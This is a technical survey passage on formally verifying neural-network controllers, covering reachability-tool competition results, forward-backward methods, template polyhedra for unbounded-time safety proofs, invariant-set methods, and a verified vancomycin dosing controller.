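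| Tool | Main sets or bounds | Verified | Falsified | Listed as unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | Polynomial zonotopes | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | Taylor models for the plant, linear bounds for the network | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | Taylor models for the plant, zonotopes for the network | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | Intervals and polytopes | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| NNV (2025) | Star sets | 9 | 6 | Not listed |

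The totals are only roughly comparable because the reported results do not cover the same instances for every tool. NNV's developers omitted its undecided benchmarks from their table and attributed the undecided results to the looseness of its sets. Sasaki and colleagues list immrax's result on the attitude-control benchmark as falsified in their table but as verified in their text.

Two other well-known tools, Verisig and POLAR, did not compete in either year, though Verisig had competed in earlier rounds. POLAR propagates Taylor models through both the network and the plant, so it represents state and control together.

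Eight of CORA's 23 instances come from one benchmark, in which a network advises a pilot how to avoid another aircraft. The specification requires safety for every acceleration the pilot might choose, but the tools checked only simplified versions in which the pilot always picks the middle acceleration or always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer together. A "verified" result therefore does not cover a pilot who switches between these choices.

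CartPole shows the effect of a long horizon. Only CORA verified it, and only with the initial set shrunk to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, which is under 3% of its original volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent control steps make the computed sets looser.

No tool has solved the 40-step spacecraft-docking benchmark, in which the speed limit depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. CORA's simulations looked stable, but its computed reach set "explodes over time". The organisers blame the nonlinear speed limit. The initial set also leaves almost no margin, because at its nearest, fastest corner the speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403. JuliaReach verified a version with half the range of initial velocities, which leaves a much wider margin.

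Splitting the initial set helps but adds computation time. CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's initial set into 1,024 pieces and verified the system in 58 minutes, while CORA took 33 seconds. JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor only when each initial position and velocity varied by 0.004 instead of 0.4.

Training can matter as much as the choice of tool. In one benchmark, a robot steers around an obstacle using either of two controllers with the same architecture. One came from ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other from a 2024 method that updates the weights using whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified the ordinary controller in 412 seconds and the set-trained one in 2.3. JuliaReach and NNV could verify only the set-trained one.

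The four returning tools decided essentially the same instances in 2026 as in 2025. The main improvement was in JuliaReach's speed. Its hardest proof, for a double pendulum, took 14 minutes, down from 40.

### Splitting the unrolled loop

CLIPPER, a verifier by Akinwande and colleagues, applies branch and bound to the entire closed loop. It builds one computation graph with a copy of the controller and the plant for every time step. It encloses each nonlinear part of the plant between two flat surfaces, as CROWN encloses a neuron between two lines, and it can tune the slopes to tighten the bounds.

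If the bounds are inconclusive, CLIPPER can split the initial set, a neuron, or the state at a step in the middle of the run. For example, it might separate trajectories that are left of centre at step 15 from those that are right of centre, and recompute the later sets for each group. To choose a split, it uses gradients to estimate which one would improve the final bound most. With a budget of 96 pieces, allowing these mid-run splits produced final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the initial set.

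The developers tested CLIPPER on discrete-time versions of 12 instances from the 2025 competition. They report that it solved ten, compared with eight for CORA and seven for immrax. But four of the 12 specifications are false, and a tool was counted as solving those if it computed the reach sets. Of the eight true specifications, CLIPPER proved six and CORA five. CLIPPER was usually faster, taking 0.5 seconds on the cruise-control benchmark, compared with 60 for CORA.

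CORA was faster than CLIPPER on three instances in which a vehicle turns. On one of them, a simple car model called the unicycle, CORA took 13 seconds and CLIPPER took 79. CLIPPER stores each reach set as a box, and its developers think it was probably slower because the rotating sets cause wrapping error, so it needs more splits to recover precision.

How the model treats time also affects whether a controller meets its specification. The single pendulum fails its specification in the discrete-time version, although CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all verified it with the same network in the competition's continuous-time version. The same network also fails in immrax's version, where the controller acts continuously instead of holding each action for 0.05 seconds.

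### Working backwards from failure

A verifier can shorten the forward calculation by also working backwards. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines the two directions in a method called FaBRIC, which computes forward sets for the first F steps and backward sets for the last B steps, then compares them where they meet.

With disturbances, a backward set can contain either the states that may reach a target (under at least one disturbance sequence) or only those that must reach it (under every sequence). To prove that the loop avoids failure, FaBRIC overapproximates the states that may reach the failure set within B steps. The loop is safe over the full horizon if no forward set intersects the failure set and the last forward set intersects none of the backward sets.

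To prove that the loop reaches a goal, FaBRIC has to underapproximate the set of states that are guaranteed to reach it, because wrongly including a single state would make the proof unsound. It samples points to propose a box, then uses forward reachability to check that every successor of a state in the box lands in the target.

Computing a backward step is difficult because very different states can lead to the same next state. FaBRIC encodes one or more steps of the loop as a MILP, requires the final state to lie in the target, and finds the smallest and largest possible value of each earlier state variable. The first bounds are loose because the encoding must cover the controller's full operating range. But the box they form is smaller than that range and still contains every such earlier state, so FaBRIC repeats the calculation inside it until the improvement is negligible. On a six-variable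 attitude controller, this repetition produced a backward set almost 3,000 times smaller than the earlier tool HyBReach-MILP's, in less time.

The savings in total running time depend on the problem. These are the times for the largest network tested on each benchmark. In TORA, the controller steadies a cart on a spring by swinging a weight.

| Benchmark | Forward + backward steps | Forward only | FaBRIC, avoid failure | FaBRIC, reach goal |
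|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 15 + 5 | 3 s | 9 s | 17 s |
| Unicycle | 47 + 3 | 2,928 s | 409 s | 385 s |
| Attitude control | 8 + 2 | 7,223 s | 4,182 s | 10,659 s |

Replacing just three forward steps with backward ones made each unicycle proof about seven times faster. But FaBRIC needs a separate run for each of the two properties, while a single forward run proves both. Counting both runs, FaBRIC was 3.7 times faster on the unicycle but took twice as long on attitude control. Akinwande and colleagues chose the split between forward and backward steps by hand and leave automating it to future work.

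### When a finite computation settles unlimited time

If no computed set touches the failure set, the invariance principle extends the proof to unlimited time as soon as a later set falls inside the union of the earlier ones. The rotating square meets this condition after two steps with zonotopes, when it returns to its starting position, but never with boxes, because each box is larger than all the earlier ones. Even the zonotope proof is fragile, because a tool that rounds its arithmetic outwards to stay sound gets a final square slightly larger than the first. A loop that contracts a little at each step leaves room for such errors.

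Exact sets can also fail the test. In the windy lane-keeping loop, the reach sets keep growing towards 2 m, so none falls inside the earlier ones. Starting from a larger set, such as every position within 2.5 m of the centre, works because one step maps that set into itself. The proof then covers the original starting positions too. In a loop with several variables and a neural controller, a suitable larger set is harder to find, and enlarging the set also loosens the network bounds.

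Backward sets can also prove safety for unlimited time. Suppose a set U contains the failure set and every state that may enter U in one step. A loop that starts outside U can then never enter it, so the states outside U form an invariant set. In the lane-keeping loop with walls at 3 m, only a vehicle at least 4 m from the centre could be at or beyond a wall one step later. Those positions are already in the failure set, so one backward step proves safety for unlimited time. In larger systems, overapproximation makes backward sets grow too, and they may spread into the initial set before they stop growing. FaBRIC's experiments used at most five backward steps and proved safety only up to the chosen horizon.

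## How do template polyhedra prove safety for unlimited time?

A forward calculation can stop, and proves safety for unlimited time, once a new set of reachable states lies inside the union of the earlier ones. For two cars on an endless road, this requires sets that leave the cars' positions unbounded. Bacci and colleagues compute such sets by using optimisation to bound them in one direction at a time.

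### Template polyhedra and support functions

A direction δ gives a weight to each state variable, and the scalar product ⟨δ, x⟩ is the weighted sum of the variables in state x. For example, if the state is (lead, ego), the positions of a lead car and the controlled car behind it, the direction (1, −1) gives the gap between the cars and (1, 0) gives the lead car's position.

The support function of a set X gives the highest value that X reaches in each direction:

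ρ_X(δ) = sup{⟨δ, x⟩ : x ∈ X}.

Here sup, the supremum, is the smallest number that no value exceeds, or infinity if the values have no upper limit.

A template Δ is a finite list of directions. The template polyhedron of X consists of all points x that satisfy

⟨δ, x⟩ ≤ ρ_X(δ) for every δ in Δ.

The template polyhedron of X is the smallest polyhedron that contains X and has faces perpendicular only to the template's directions. Suppose the lead car is at 5 and the ego car is somewhere between 0 and 2. The gap is then at most 5, and its negative is at most −3. With the template {(1, −1), (−1, 1)}, the template polyhedron is the set of all states with a gap between 3 and 5. It includes the state with the lead car at 5 and the ego car at 1, and also the state with them at 1,005 and 1,001.

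Boxes and octagons are template polyhedra too. With n state variables, a box uses 2n directions and an octagon uses 2n². The cruise-control model has six variables (the position, speed and acceleration of each car). A box therefore needs 12 directions and an octagon 72, while the template the researchers designed for the model has eight.

A bad template can stop a proof from succeeding but cannot make it unsound, because the template polyhedron contains the original set whatever the directions are.

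### A cruise-control proof by hand

A toy version of cruise control shows why the choice of directions matters. The lead car moves 2 units per step. The ego car moves 1 unit per step if the gap is at most 4, and 3 units otherwise. The gap starts between 3 and 5, and the cars crash if it falls to zero or less.

With a template that bounds only the gap, the initial set X₀ is every state with a gap in [3, 5]. The verifier treats the two actions separately:

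- The ego car drives slowly when the gap is in [3, 4]. The gap grows by 1, to [4, 5].
- It drives fast when the gap is between 4 and 5. The gap shrinks by 1, to [3, 4].

Both results lie inside [3, 5], so the calculation closes after one step. The gap never falls below 3, however long the cars drive.

Now suppose the template also bounds the lead car's position from above, and the lead car starts at 5. The bound is 5 at the start, then 7, 9, 11 and so on. Every new set contains a position that no earlier set contains, so the calculation never closes. More precision cannot help, because closing would mean that finitely many sets, each with a furthest position, contain every reachable state, and the lead car eventually passes any position. Boxes and octagons both bound positions from above, so both fail on this loop.

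A lower bound on position does not prevent a later set from lying inside an earlier one. The lead car's position is at least 5 at the start and at least 7 one step later, so the second set lies inside the first. Only an upper bound on a quantity that keeps growing, or a lower bound on one that keeps falling, prevents this containment.

A template with too few directions also fails to prove safety. For example, if a template only bounds the lead car's position from below, the computed set is immediately contained in an earlier one, but these sets allow the ego car to be anywhere, including at the lead car's position.

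### Which quantities to bound

The real cruise-control template sets upper and lower bounds on the gap, the difference between the two cars' speeds, the lead car's speed and the ego car's acceleration. Working backwards from a crash shows why each quantity is included.

Whether the cars crash depends on the gap between them. The next gap depends on the current gap and the speed difference, so a template without the speed difference would allow any closing speed and therefore a crash at the next step. The next speed difference depends on the ego car's acceleration, which the controller sets. The controller's inputs are the gap and the ego car's speed, which equals the lead car's speed minus the speed difference. None of this depends on where the cars are along the road, so the template can leave out both positions.

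### Computing the next polyhedra

In the full method, the controller might not receive the exact state x. Its input is y = g(x) + d, where g selects the quantities that the sensors measure and d is sensor noise from a fixed set D. The plant's update function may also have several cases. For example, a bouncing ball follows one formula in the air and another when it hits the ground.

The verifier takes one polyhedron P at a time and solves a separate MILP for each combination of an action a, a case f′ of the update function and a direction δ:

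maximise ⟨δ, x′⟩ subject to

- x lies in P and in the region where case f′ applies;
- y = g(x) + d, with d in D;
- the network chooses action a when it reads y;
- x′ = f′(x, a) + c, with c in C.

The big-M encoding and the argmax inequalities express the third condition. The sets P, C and D and the region for each case must be convex polyhedra so that linear inequalities can describe them. The maximum is the support value of the possible next states in direction δ, and the support values for all directions define one new template polyhedron. If the constraints have no solution, the controller never takes that action in that case from P, so that combination adds no new polyhedron.

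In the toy loop, a network with the outputs o_slow = 4 and o_fast = gap makes the right choices. For the slow action, the verifier maximises gap + 1 subject to 3 ≤ gap ≤ 5 and gap ≤ 4, which gives 5. Maximising −(gap + 1) under the same constraints gives −4, so the new gap lies in [4, 5]. Two similar maximisations show that the fast action leads to a new gap in [3, 4]. At a gap of exactly 4 the outputs tie, and the verifier includes both actions.

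Because the same variable x appears in the plant equation and, through y, in the network's input, the calculation keeps the link between state and control that interval arithmetic loses. For a linear plant, each support value is exact, and the only error comes from enclosing the next states in the template's shape.

Sensor noise makes both actions possible near a decision boundary. If the toy car misreads the gap by up to 0.5, it may drive slowly at any gap up to 4.5 and fast at any gap from 3.5. The first step then gives gaps of [4, 5.5] for the slow action and [2.5, 4] for the fast one, and neither lies inside [3, 5]. The second step gives four polyhedra:

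| From | Slow action | Fast action |
|---|---|---|
| [4, 5.5] | [5, 5.5] | [3, 4.5] |
| [2.5, 4] | [3.5, 5] | [2.5, 3] |

Each of these lies inside an earlier polyhedron, so the calculation closes after two steps instead of one, and the gap never falls below 2.5. With a trained network, noise can also add polyhedra and make the calculation take more steps to close.

With two actions, the number of polyhedra could double at every step. The verifier avoids this by discarding polyhedra that others already cover. This check is easy when two polyhedra share a template, because the first lies inside the second exactly when its support value is no larger in every template direction. Most of the computing time goes to optimisation. Cruise control has two actions and eight directions, so each polyhedron can require 16 MILPs, and a proof with several hundred polyhedra requires thousands.

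### Nonlinear plants

A MILP cannot contain the sines and cosines that describe a swinging pole, so Bacci and colleagues replace such formulas with a lookup table. They draw a box around the values that the relevant variables take in P, cut it into small cells, and use interval arithmetic to compute an output interval for each cell. The MILP has a binary variable for each cell, and exactly one cell is active. The constraints restrict the state to the active cell and the output to that cell's interval.

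If a single cell covers sin θ for θ between 0 and 0.2 radians, the solver may pair θ = 0 with an output of 0.199, although the true value is 0. With two cells, the output at θ = 0 is at most 0.1. Smaller cells reduce the error further, but each cell adds a binary variable, and halving the cell width in two variables quadruples the number of cells. Bacci halves the cells until they are no larger than a size the user sets.

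The box must be finite, so the template has to bound every variable in the nonlinear formulas. The MILP includes the linear parts of the plant exactly, so they need no table.

### The stopping test

After each step, the verifier stops with an inconclusive answer if any polyhedron overlaps the failure set. Otherwise, it returns "safe" if the calculation has closed. The union of the sets then satisfies the invariance principle for every disturbance in C and every sensor error in D, because the MILPs covered them all.

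A set can lie inside a union without lying inside any one member. For example, the interval [3, 5] is inside the union of [3, 4] and [4, 5] but inside neither interval. A verifier that compares polyhedra only in pairs remains sound but may close later than necessary, or never.

Nothing guarantees that either check will ever stop the calculation. In their experiments, the researchers stopped each attempt after 300 seconds.

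### Three test environments

The researchers trained their controllers, or agents, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 neurons, or 32 for the bouncing ball.

In the bouncing-ball environment, a ball starts 7 to 10 m above the ground and rebounds at 90% of its impact speed. Every 0.1 seconds the controller either does nothing or hits the ball downwards, adding 4 m/s. During training, the controller earned a point for each step in which the ball moved faster than 1 m/s and lost a point for each hit. Bacci defines failure as a height and velocity of exactly zero, which is a weak requirement because a ball that rises by a millimetre still counts as bouncing. Height and speed both stay bounded, so boxes and octagons both worked.

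The cruise-control agents had one of two rewards. The simple one gave a point for each step without a crash, and the other also penalised the square of the distance from a target gap. Before attempting a proof, the researchers required agents with the simple reward to reach the full average score of 1,000, so most of the agents they tried to verify had already passed a test. Proof attempts with boxes and octagons failed here, either because the shapes touched the failure set or because the computation ran out of time.

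In the cart-pole environment, the controller pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, all of which start between −0.05 and 0.05. The controller fails if the pole tilts by 12 degrees or more. The researchers trained six agents, using three rewards and two step lengths, and tried to verify each with steps of 0.02 and 0.001 seconds. Every attempt using boxes or octagons over all four variables failed. They then used an octagon over just the angle and angular velocity.

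These are the results. The last three columns give averages over the successful proofs.

| Environment | Template | Proved safe | Steps to closure | Polyhedra | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | Box | 11 of 11 | 237 | 477 | 40 s |
| Bouncing ball | Octagon | 11 of 11 | 203 | 411 | 47 s |
| Cruise control, no noise | Custom | 20 of 22 | 467 | 610 | 171 s |
| Cruise control, noise up to 0.05 | Custom | 5 of 22 | 226 | 337 | 124 s |
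| Cart-pole, 0.001 s steps | Custom | 4 of 6 | 27 | 18 | 67 s |
| Cart-pole, 0.02 s steps | Custom | 3 of 6 | 100 | 125 | 174 s |

For the bouncing ball, the octagons closed in fewer steps than the boxes but took longer to compute, because they have twice as many directions to optimise. In cruise control without noise, the sets closed after an average of 467 steps, or about 47 seconds of driving. That is less than half a training episode, but the proof also covers all later steps. The choice of reward had little effect on whether a proof succeeded.

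The researchers also tried a simpler method for unbounded time. It analysed the network alone to find the range of sensor readings that could trigger each action, then used those ranges as rules for the plant. This baseline failed on every agent, probably because separate ranges for each reading lose the relation between them. For example, if a car brakes when the gap is small relative to its speed, both braking and accelerating can occur over nearly the full range of gaps and speeds. In the simplified model, the car may then accelerate into the car ahead.

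### Unproved agents may still be safe

With sensor noise added, the verifier proved 5 of the 22 cruise-control agents safe within 300 seconds and reached no verdict on the other 17. The paper states that only a few of the agents previously proved safe "retained safety" under noise, but the experiment does not show that the others became unsafe, and the paper reports no real trajectory that ends in a crash.

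The noise is at most 5 cm in the gap and 0.05 m/s in the speed. Some controllers may have so little safety margin that errors of this size cause a crash, but noise also gives the verifier more polyhedra to process and makes its sets larger. The successful proofs with noise needed fewer steps and less time on average than those without, which suggests that the verifier finished only the easier agents within the limit.

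The same caution applies to the two unproved agents without noise and to the unproved cart-pole agents. The success rates measure the agents and the verifier together, under one time limit and one template for each environment.

### An inconsistency in the cruise-control setup

The published cruise-control figures cannot all be correct. The lead car starts between 40 and 50 m along the road and the ego car between 0 and 10 m, so the initial gap may be as small as 30 m. The ego car starts at 36 m/s and the lead car drives at 28 m/s. Braking at 1 m/s², the ego car needs 8 seconds to match the lead car's speed, and in that time the gap shrinks by 32 m, which is more than the smallest initial gap.

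From a gap of 30 m, even a car that brakes at every step hits the lead car after about 6 seconds. No controller is therefore safe from every initial state, so a sound verifier could not have proved 20 of them safe. Bacci's thesis repeats the figures. The software may have used a different starting gap, speed or braking rate from those printed, or it may contain an error. Until someone resolves this, the counts of 20 and 5 cannot be treated as proven results for the model as published.

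The mismatch weakens the experimental evidence that the method works on larger controllers. It does not affect the method's logic, and the toy example shows that a template on the gap can work.

### The gap in the cart-pole proof

The cart-pole template does not bound the cart's position, and the researchers removed the standard task's position limit. A controller that balances the pole while the cart rolls away forever would therefore count as safe. That may be acceptable for studying balance, but not for a cart on a real track.

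The network causes a more serious problem because it takes all four variables as input, and the template leaves two of them, the cart's position and velocity, unbounded. If a neuron has a nonzero weight on position, no finite M is large enough for a sound big-M encoding.

The published explanations do not resolve this. In the accepted manuscript, Bacci and colleagues call M a sufficiently large bound that "neither imposes bounds on systems' states nor on the time horizon". In the final version, they say they set M high enough "so as not to constrain the system's states". Chapter 4 of Bacci's thesis gives two options, reachable bounds and experiment. Neither helps, because the template supplies no bounds for the cart's position and velocity, and an experiment can test only some of their values. None of the three texts gives the value of M or limits for these two variables.

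The "safe" verdicts suggest that M excluded some states. Far enough along the track, a ReLU network's outputs are linear in the cart's position. Unless the two outputs grow at exactly the same rate, the network eventually chooses the same action at every angle and angular velocity in the template. The sets don't retain the cart's position between steps, so a verifier that covered all positions would have to allow that same push at every step. A constant push topples the pole, so such a verifier could not have returned "safe".

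If M is large enough for every cart position and velocity within stated limits, the calculation still proves a weaker result: the pole stays up for as long as the cart stays within those limits. Extending this to unlimited time would require proving that the cart never leaves them, or training a controller that reads only the pole's angle and angular velocity.

Cruise control and the bouncing ball do not have this problem, because their templates bound everything that their networks read.

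### Choosing templates automatically

An engineer can reuse a template after retraining a controller, since one template served all the agents for the same plant. But a new plant needs a new handmade template. Bacci and colleagues list automatic refinement as a possible extension of their work. Mirco Giacobbe, one of the three, had already co-written a 2017 paper on using counterexamples to refine template polyhedra for systems without neural networks.

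A verifier can find directions by simulating the loop and applying principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the sampled states vary most and least. *Automatic Dynamic Parallelotope Bundles for Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems* (2021) traces this idea through several earlier methods. For two cars travelling together, most of the variation is along the road, roughly in the direction (1, 1). The perpendicular direction, (1, −1), measures the gap between them. The analysis would therefore find the gap direction, which the proof needs, but it would also return the direction along the road, which prevents closure, and the verifier would still have to determine which to drop.

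*Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2022) derives the template directions from the network's weights. Each layer stretches and rotates the set, which turns its faces. For example, if a layer doubles the first variable, the face x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 becomes y₁/2 + y₂ ≤ 1. The method calculates the new directions layer by layer. When a weight matrix has no inverse, it uses a pseudo-inverse as a substitute. After each ReLU layer, it adds a face for every neuron because ReLU outputs cannot be negative. Finally, it removes directions that nearly coincide.

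The template adapts automatically to the loop at every step. In a test on a quadrotor model with six state variables, Entesari and Fazlyab computed tight sets for 12 steps in 214 seconds, solving 426 optimisation problems. Two earlier methods, with their own templates, took 19 seconds and 36 minutes.

This approach covers only bounded time and would be hard to extend to a loop such as cruise control. Entesari and Fazlyab prove that their templates always produce bounded sets when the weight matrices have full rank. That is useful for a short horizon, but a bounded set can't contain every future position of cars that keep driving. Directions that change at every step also make it harder to check whether a new set lies inside an old one, because the verifier can't just compare two lists of support values.

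The 2022 method of Bacci and Parker automatically chooses where to split a polyhedron, but only along directions that the user has fixed in advance. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, instead train the controller so that a polytope (a bounded polyhedron) becomes a certified invariant set. Their approach requires access to the training process, whereas the 2021 method can be used on a ReLU controller that is already trained.

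## What other methods prove that a neural controller never leaves a safe set?

The template method builds its invariant set from the initial states, one time step at a time. A verifier can also start with a complete candidate set and check whether the loop can ever leave it. A failed check rules out that candidate, but the controller may still be safe.

The candidate can come from an engineer, a training procedure, a proof about the plant or the failure set itself. Its source determines how much human work the proof takes and what it means if the proof fails.

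### Checking the boundary

When a plant moves continuously, a trajectory can leave a set only by crossing its boundary, so the verifier only has to show that the motion never points outwards there. A box in n variables has 2n faces, and on each face only one variable's rate of change matters. For example, on the face x = 1, x must not be increasing.

Boxes fail this test for many mechanical systems. Suppose a controller sets the acceleration u of a cart with position x and velocity v, and the candidate is the box with x and v between −1 and 1. A cart at x = 1 with positive velocity leaves the box whatever the controller does.

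A slanted shape avoids the problem. Take the controller u = −2x − 3v and measure the state by p = x + v and q = 2x + v. Their rates of change are

dp/dt = −2p and dq/dt = −q.

Both quantities shrink towards zero, so the parallelogram with p and q between −1 and 1 is invariant. A neural controller also keeps the cart inside if its output stays within 1 of −2x − 3v on the boundary. Linear bounds on the network can prove that the output stays this close.

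In *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023), Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan use interval analysis to check whether a candidate set is invariant. The candidate can be a box or a parallelotope, the higher-dimensional version of a parallelogram. If it passes, their method can also derive a nested family of invariant sets inside it. Song and colleagues point out that the method does not specify how to find another candidate if the first one fails.

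### Learning the shape of the set

A discrete-time loop can jump over a boundary, so the verifier has to check where every state in the set goes. α,β-CROWN can do this for a box, but some safe loops have no invariant box. For example, if each step rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 10%, some corner of any box lands outside it. Every disc around the origin is invariant, however, and a change of coordinates can turn a disc into a square.

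Song and colleagues learn such a change of coordinates with an invertible neural network, which maps each state to a unique point and back. Their candidate set is always the cube where every new coordinate is between −1 and 1. Training adjusts the coordinates until sampled states in the cube stay inside it for three steps. The samples include boundary states, the worst violations found by gradient search, and difficult cases from earlier rounds.

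Training alone does not prove invariance, so α,β-CROWN then checks one step of the loop from every state in the cube. A "true" result proves that the corresponding curved set in the original coordinates is invariant. Any other result means only that these coordinates did not yield a proof.

The method found an invariant set for all 45 controllers in the experiments. The last column compares each set's volume with that of a box domain experts specified as a preferred size.

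| Plant | State variables | Neurons | Controllers | Volume relative to preferred box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 128 | 20 | 52–73% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 128 | 20 | 4–150% |
| Vertical take-off aircraft, in a plane | 6 | 24 | 5 | 0.016–0.025% |

The aircraft sets are thin and curved. Judging by the median widths and volume, a typical one fills about 0.3% of the smallest box around it. A state can therefore have every variable within the proven set's range and still lie outside the set.

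A comparison method found no invariant sets, but it was a weak baseline because Song and colleagues ran it with the controller frozen. Its developers designed it to train a controller and a certificate together.

The experiments also tested only for invariance and did not specify which states count as failure. For the cart-pole, the median set is 0.632 radians wide in the pole's angle, or about 18 degrees on each side of upright. The template experiments counted a tilt of 12 degrees as failure. By that standard, at least half of the cart-pole sets contain failure states, so they cannot be used to prove safety.

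The proofs cover only the moments when the controller acts. To cover the motion between those moments, Song and colleagues propose enlarging the set by a bound on that motion, but they accept omitting the enlargement when the time step is small enough. Omitting it is an approximation, so a rigorous proof for a continuous plant still needs the bound.

### Training the controller to fit the set

*Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* starts with a set supplied by the user and trains the controller until that set becomes invariant.

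The method represents the set as a hybrid zonotope, which can describe non-convex shapes, and computes its exact image after one step. It then finds the smallest factor by which the starting set can be scaled with its image still touching the forbidden region outside. If that factor is greater than 1, the set is invariant, so the goal of training is to raise it above 1. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) gives no useful gradient, so training uses a smoothed linear relaxation and runs an exact MILP check every five iterations to determine when to stop.

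The test used a discrete-time version of the cart above, with steps of 0.1 seconds. The safe region was a non-convex union of two convex regions. The researchers started with a network with three hidden neurons that imitated a poor controller, and the MILP confirmed invariance after 625 iterations and 12.6 seconds.

Even on this simple plant, training failed with a higher learning rate or a simpler optimiser. A failed run may therefore mean that the settings were poor or that no controller can keep the loop inside the chosen set. Training time also rises quickly with network size. In a separate test on a single network evaluation, one training iteration took 0.003 seconds for 10 neurons and nearly 12 seconds for 240.

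### When the network models the plant

Some research on invariant sets uses a neural network to model the plant rather than to control it. The goal is then to find a controlled invariant set, in which every state has at least one allowed action that keeps the system in the set. Finding one shows that safe control is possible, but a particular controller may still output a different action that takes the system out of the set.

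*Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (Ye, Zhang and Xu, 2026) approximates the largest controlled invariant set. The algorithm starts with the whole allowed region and keeps a box if one action provably sends every state in it back into the region still under consideration. It splits boxes that fail and discards those already too small to split. It repeats this until nothing changes, and the remaining boxes form a controlled invariant set. A second calculation finds boxes from which no sequence of actions can keep the system in the allowed region forever. Boxes in neither group remain undecided.

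For a lane-keeping model with 12 hidden neurons, finding the controlled invariant set took less than four seconds even on the finest grid. A navigation problem with 768 hidden neurons took 34 minutes on its finest grid, although both problems have only two state variables. In earlier work, *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used MILP to find such sets for ReLU plant models, then used them to constrain a planner that optimises its actions while the system runs.

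These results hold only for the learned model. The same shrinking procedure could verify a fixed neural controller if it tested only that controller's action in each state.

### Reducing an infinite-time proof to one query

An engineer can often prove that a plant is safe under any controller that follows certain rules. These rules form a control envelope, which specifies the allowed actions in each state without choosing among them. Engineers can prove envelopes safe with the proof assistant KeYmaera X. It uses differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine program decisions with differential equations.

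VerSAILLE, a method by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, extends such proofs to neural controllers. Their 2024 paper *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* shows how to turn an envelope into a condition on the network. If the network never chooses an action outside the envelope, the unlimited-time proof also applies to the network.

For example, suppose a car is d metres from a wall and approaches it at v m/s. Every second its controller chooses to accelerate or brake, in both cases at 1 m/s². The car needs v²/2 metres to stop, so the natural candidate is the set of states with d ≥ v²/2. Braking always keeps the car in this set. Accelerating for a second raises the speed to v + 1 and uses up v + ½ metres, so the envelope allows it only if

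d − v − ½ ≥ (v + 1)²/2, which simplifies to d ≥ v²/2 + 2v + 1.

At 10 m/s, the car can still stop from 50 m away, but it may accelerate only if it is at least 71 m away. The proof now only requires showing that the network never accelerates when d is at least v²/2 but less than v²/2 + 2v + 1. This check does not involve the car's motion or the number of time steps. If the car starts within 200 m of the wall, d stays below 200 and v below 20, so the verifier only has to search a bounded region.

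### Mosaic: polynomial conditions on a ReLU network

The condition contains v², but most network verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer handle the nonlinear term with an algorithm they call Mosaic, which is unrelated to MOSAIC, Bacci and Parker's method for bounding the probability of failure.

Mosaic divides the problem into pieces and replaces the polynomials with linear bounds on each piece. In the example, the curve v²/2 + 2v + 1 lies below the line 7v + 1 for speeds between 1 and 9 m/s, and meets it at 0 and 10. An ordinary verifier can check whether the network ever accelerates when d is less than 7v + 1. If it never does, the network satisfies the envelope at all these speeds.

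Suppose instead that the verifier finds the network accelerating when it is 30 m away and already moving at 5 m/s. This breaks the linear rule, which requires 36 m, but satisfies the true rule, which requires only 23.5 m. Mosaic therefore checks the original polynomial throughout the network's linear region around the apparent counterexample. Combining linear bounds with exact checks makes the algorithm sound and complete for polynomial conditions on piecewise-linear networks.

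Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer mainly tested their method on a benchmark in which networks advise a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They proved safety for unlimited time in two scenarios, and the proofs cover the aircraft's motion as well as the advice. In the unsafe scenarios, their tool listed all the regions where the networks violated the envelope.

A network that violates the envelope doesn't always cause a crash. In the wall example, accelerating too late makes a crash unavoidable, but the car might never reach a state in which the network would do that. An envelope may also forbid some safe actions. Someone has to find a good envelope and prove it for each new kind of plant, but doesn't have to repeat this work after retraining the network.

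### A proof for drug dosing

*Vancomycert* describes VerSAILLE as its closest predecessor and applies the same division of labour to medicine. The controller chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin, which can damage the kidneys if too much builds up in the blood. The invariant set contains every concentration c from zero to a safety limit C_safe.

After a dose D, the added concentration rises to a peak and then declines. In the model, the peak is proportional to D. For example, with absorption at a rate of 1 per hour and elimination at 0.1 per hour, it comes after about 2.6 hours and equals 0.77·D/V, where V is the volume in which the drug spreads. If the network f chooses the dose, the condition on it is

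c + 0.77·f(c)/V ≤ C_safe.

The plant follows a nonlinear curve between doses, but this condition is linear in c and f(c), so Marabou can check it.

The rest is a proof by induction. It assumes that the concentration is within the limit when a dose is due. If the doses are far enough apart, earlier ones have already peaked, so their contribution only falls. The new dose adds at most its own peak, which the condition keeps within the limit. The researchers wrote this argument in Rocq, a proof assistant that checks every step. Vehicle, a specification language, generated both the Marabou queries and the matching assumptions in Rocq.

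The network has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 neurons. It takes the concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight as inputs. The Rocq proof holds for any suitable absorption and elimination rates, but Marabou needs specific values, so patients with different rates need separate queries.

The proof has two weak points. First, Rocq accepts Marabou's answer as an axiom, so a bug in Marabou could make the conclusion false. Second, the only safe dose at the concentration limit is zero, but the exported network always outputs a slightly positive dose. The full specification therefore requires a dose below a small threshold whenever the concentration is within 1% of the limit, and treats that dose as zero. The guarantee applies only if the deployed controller also rounds such doses down to zero.

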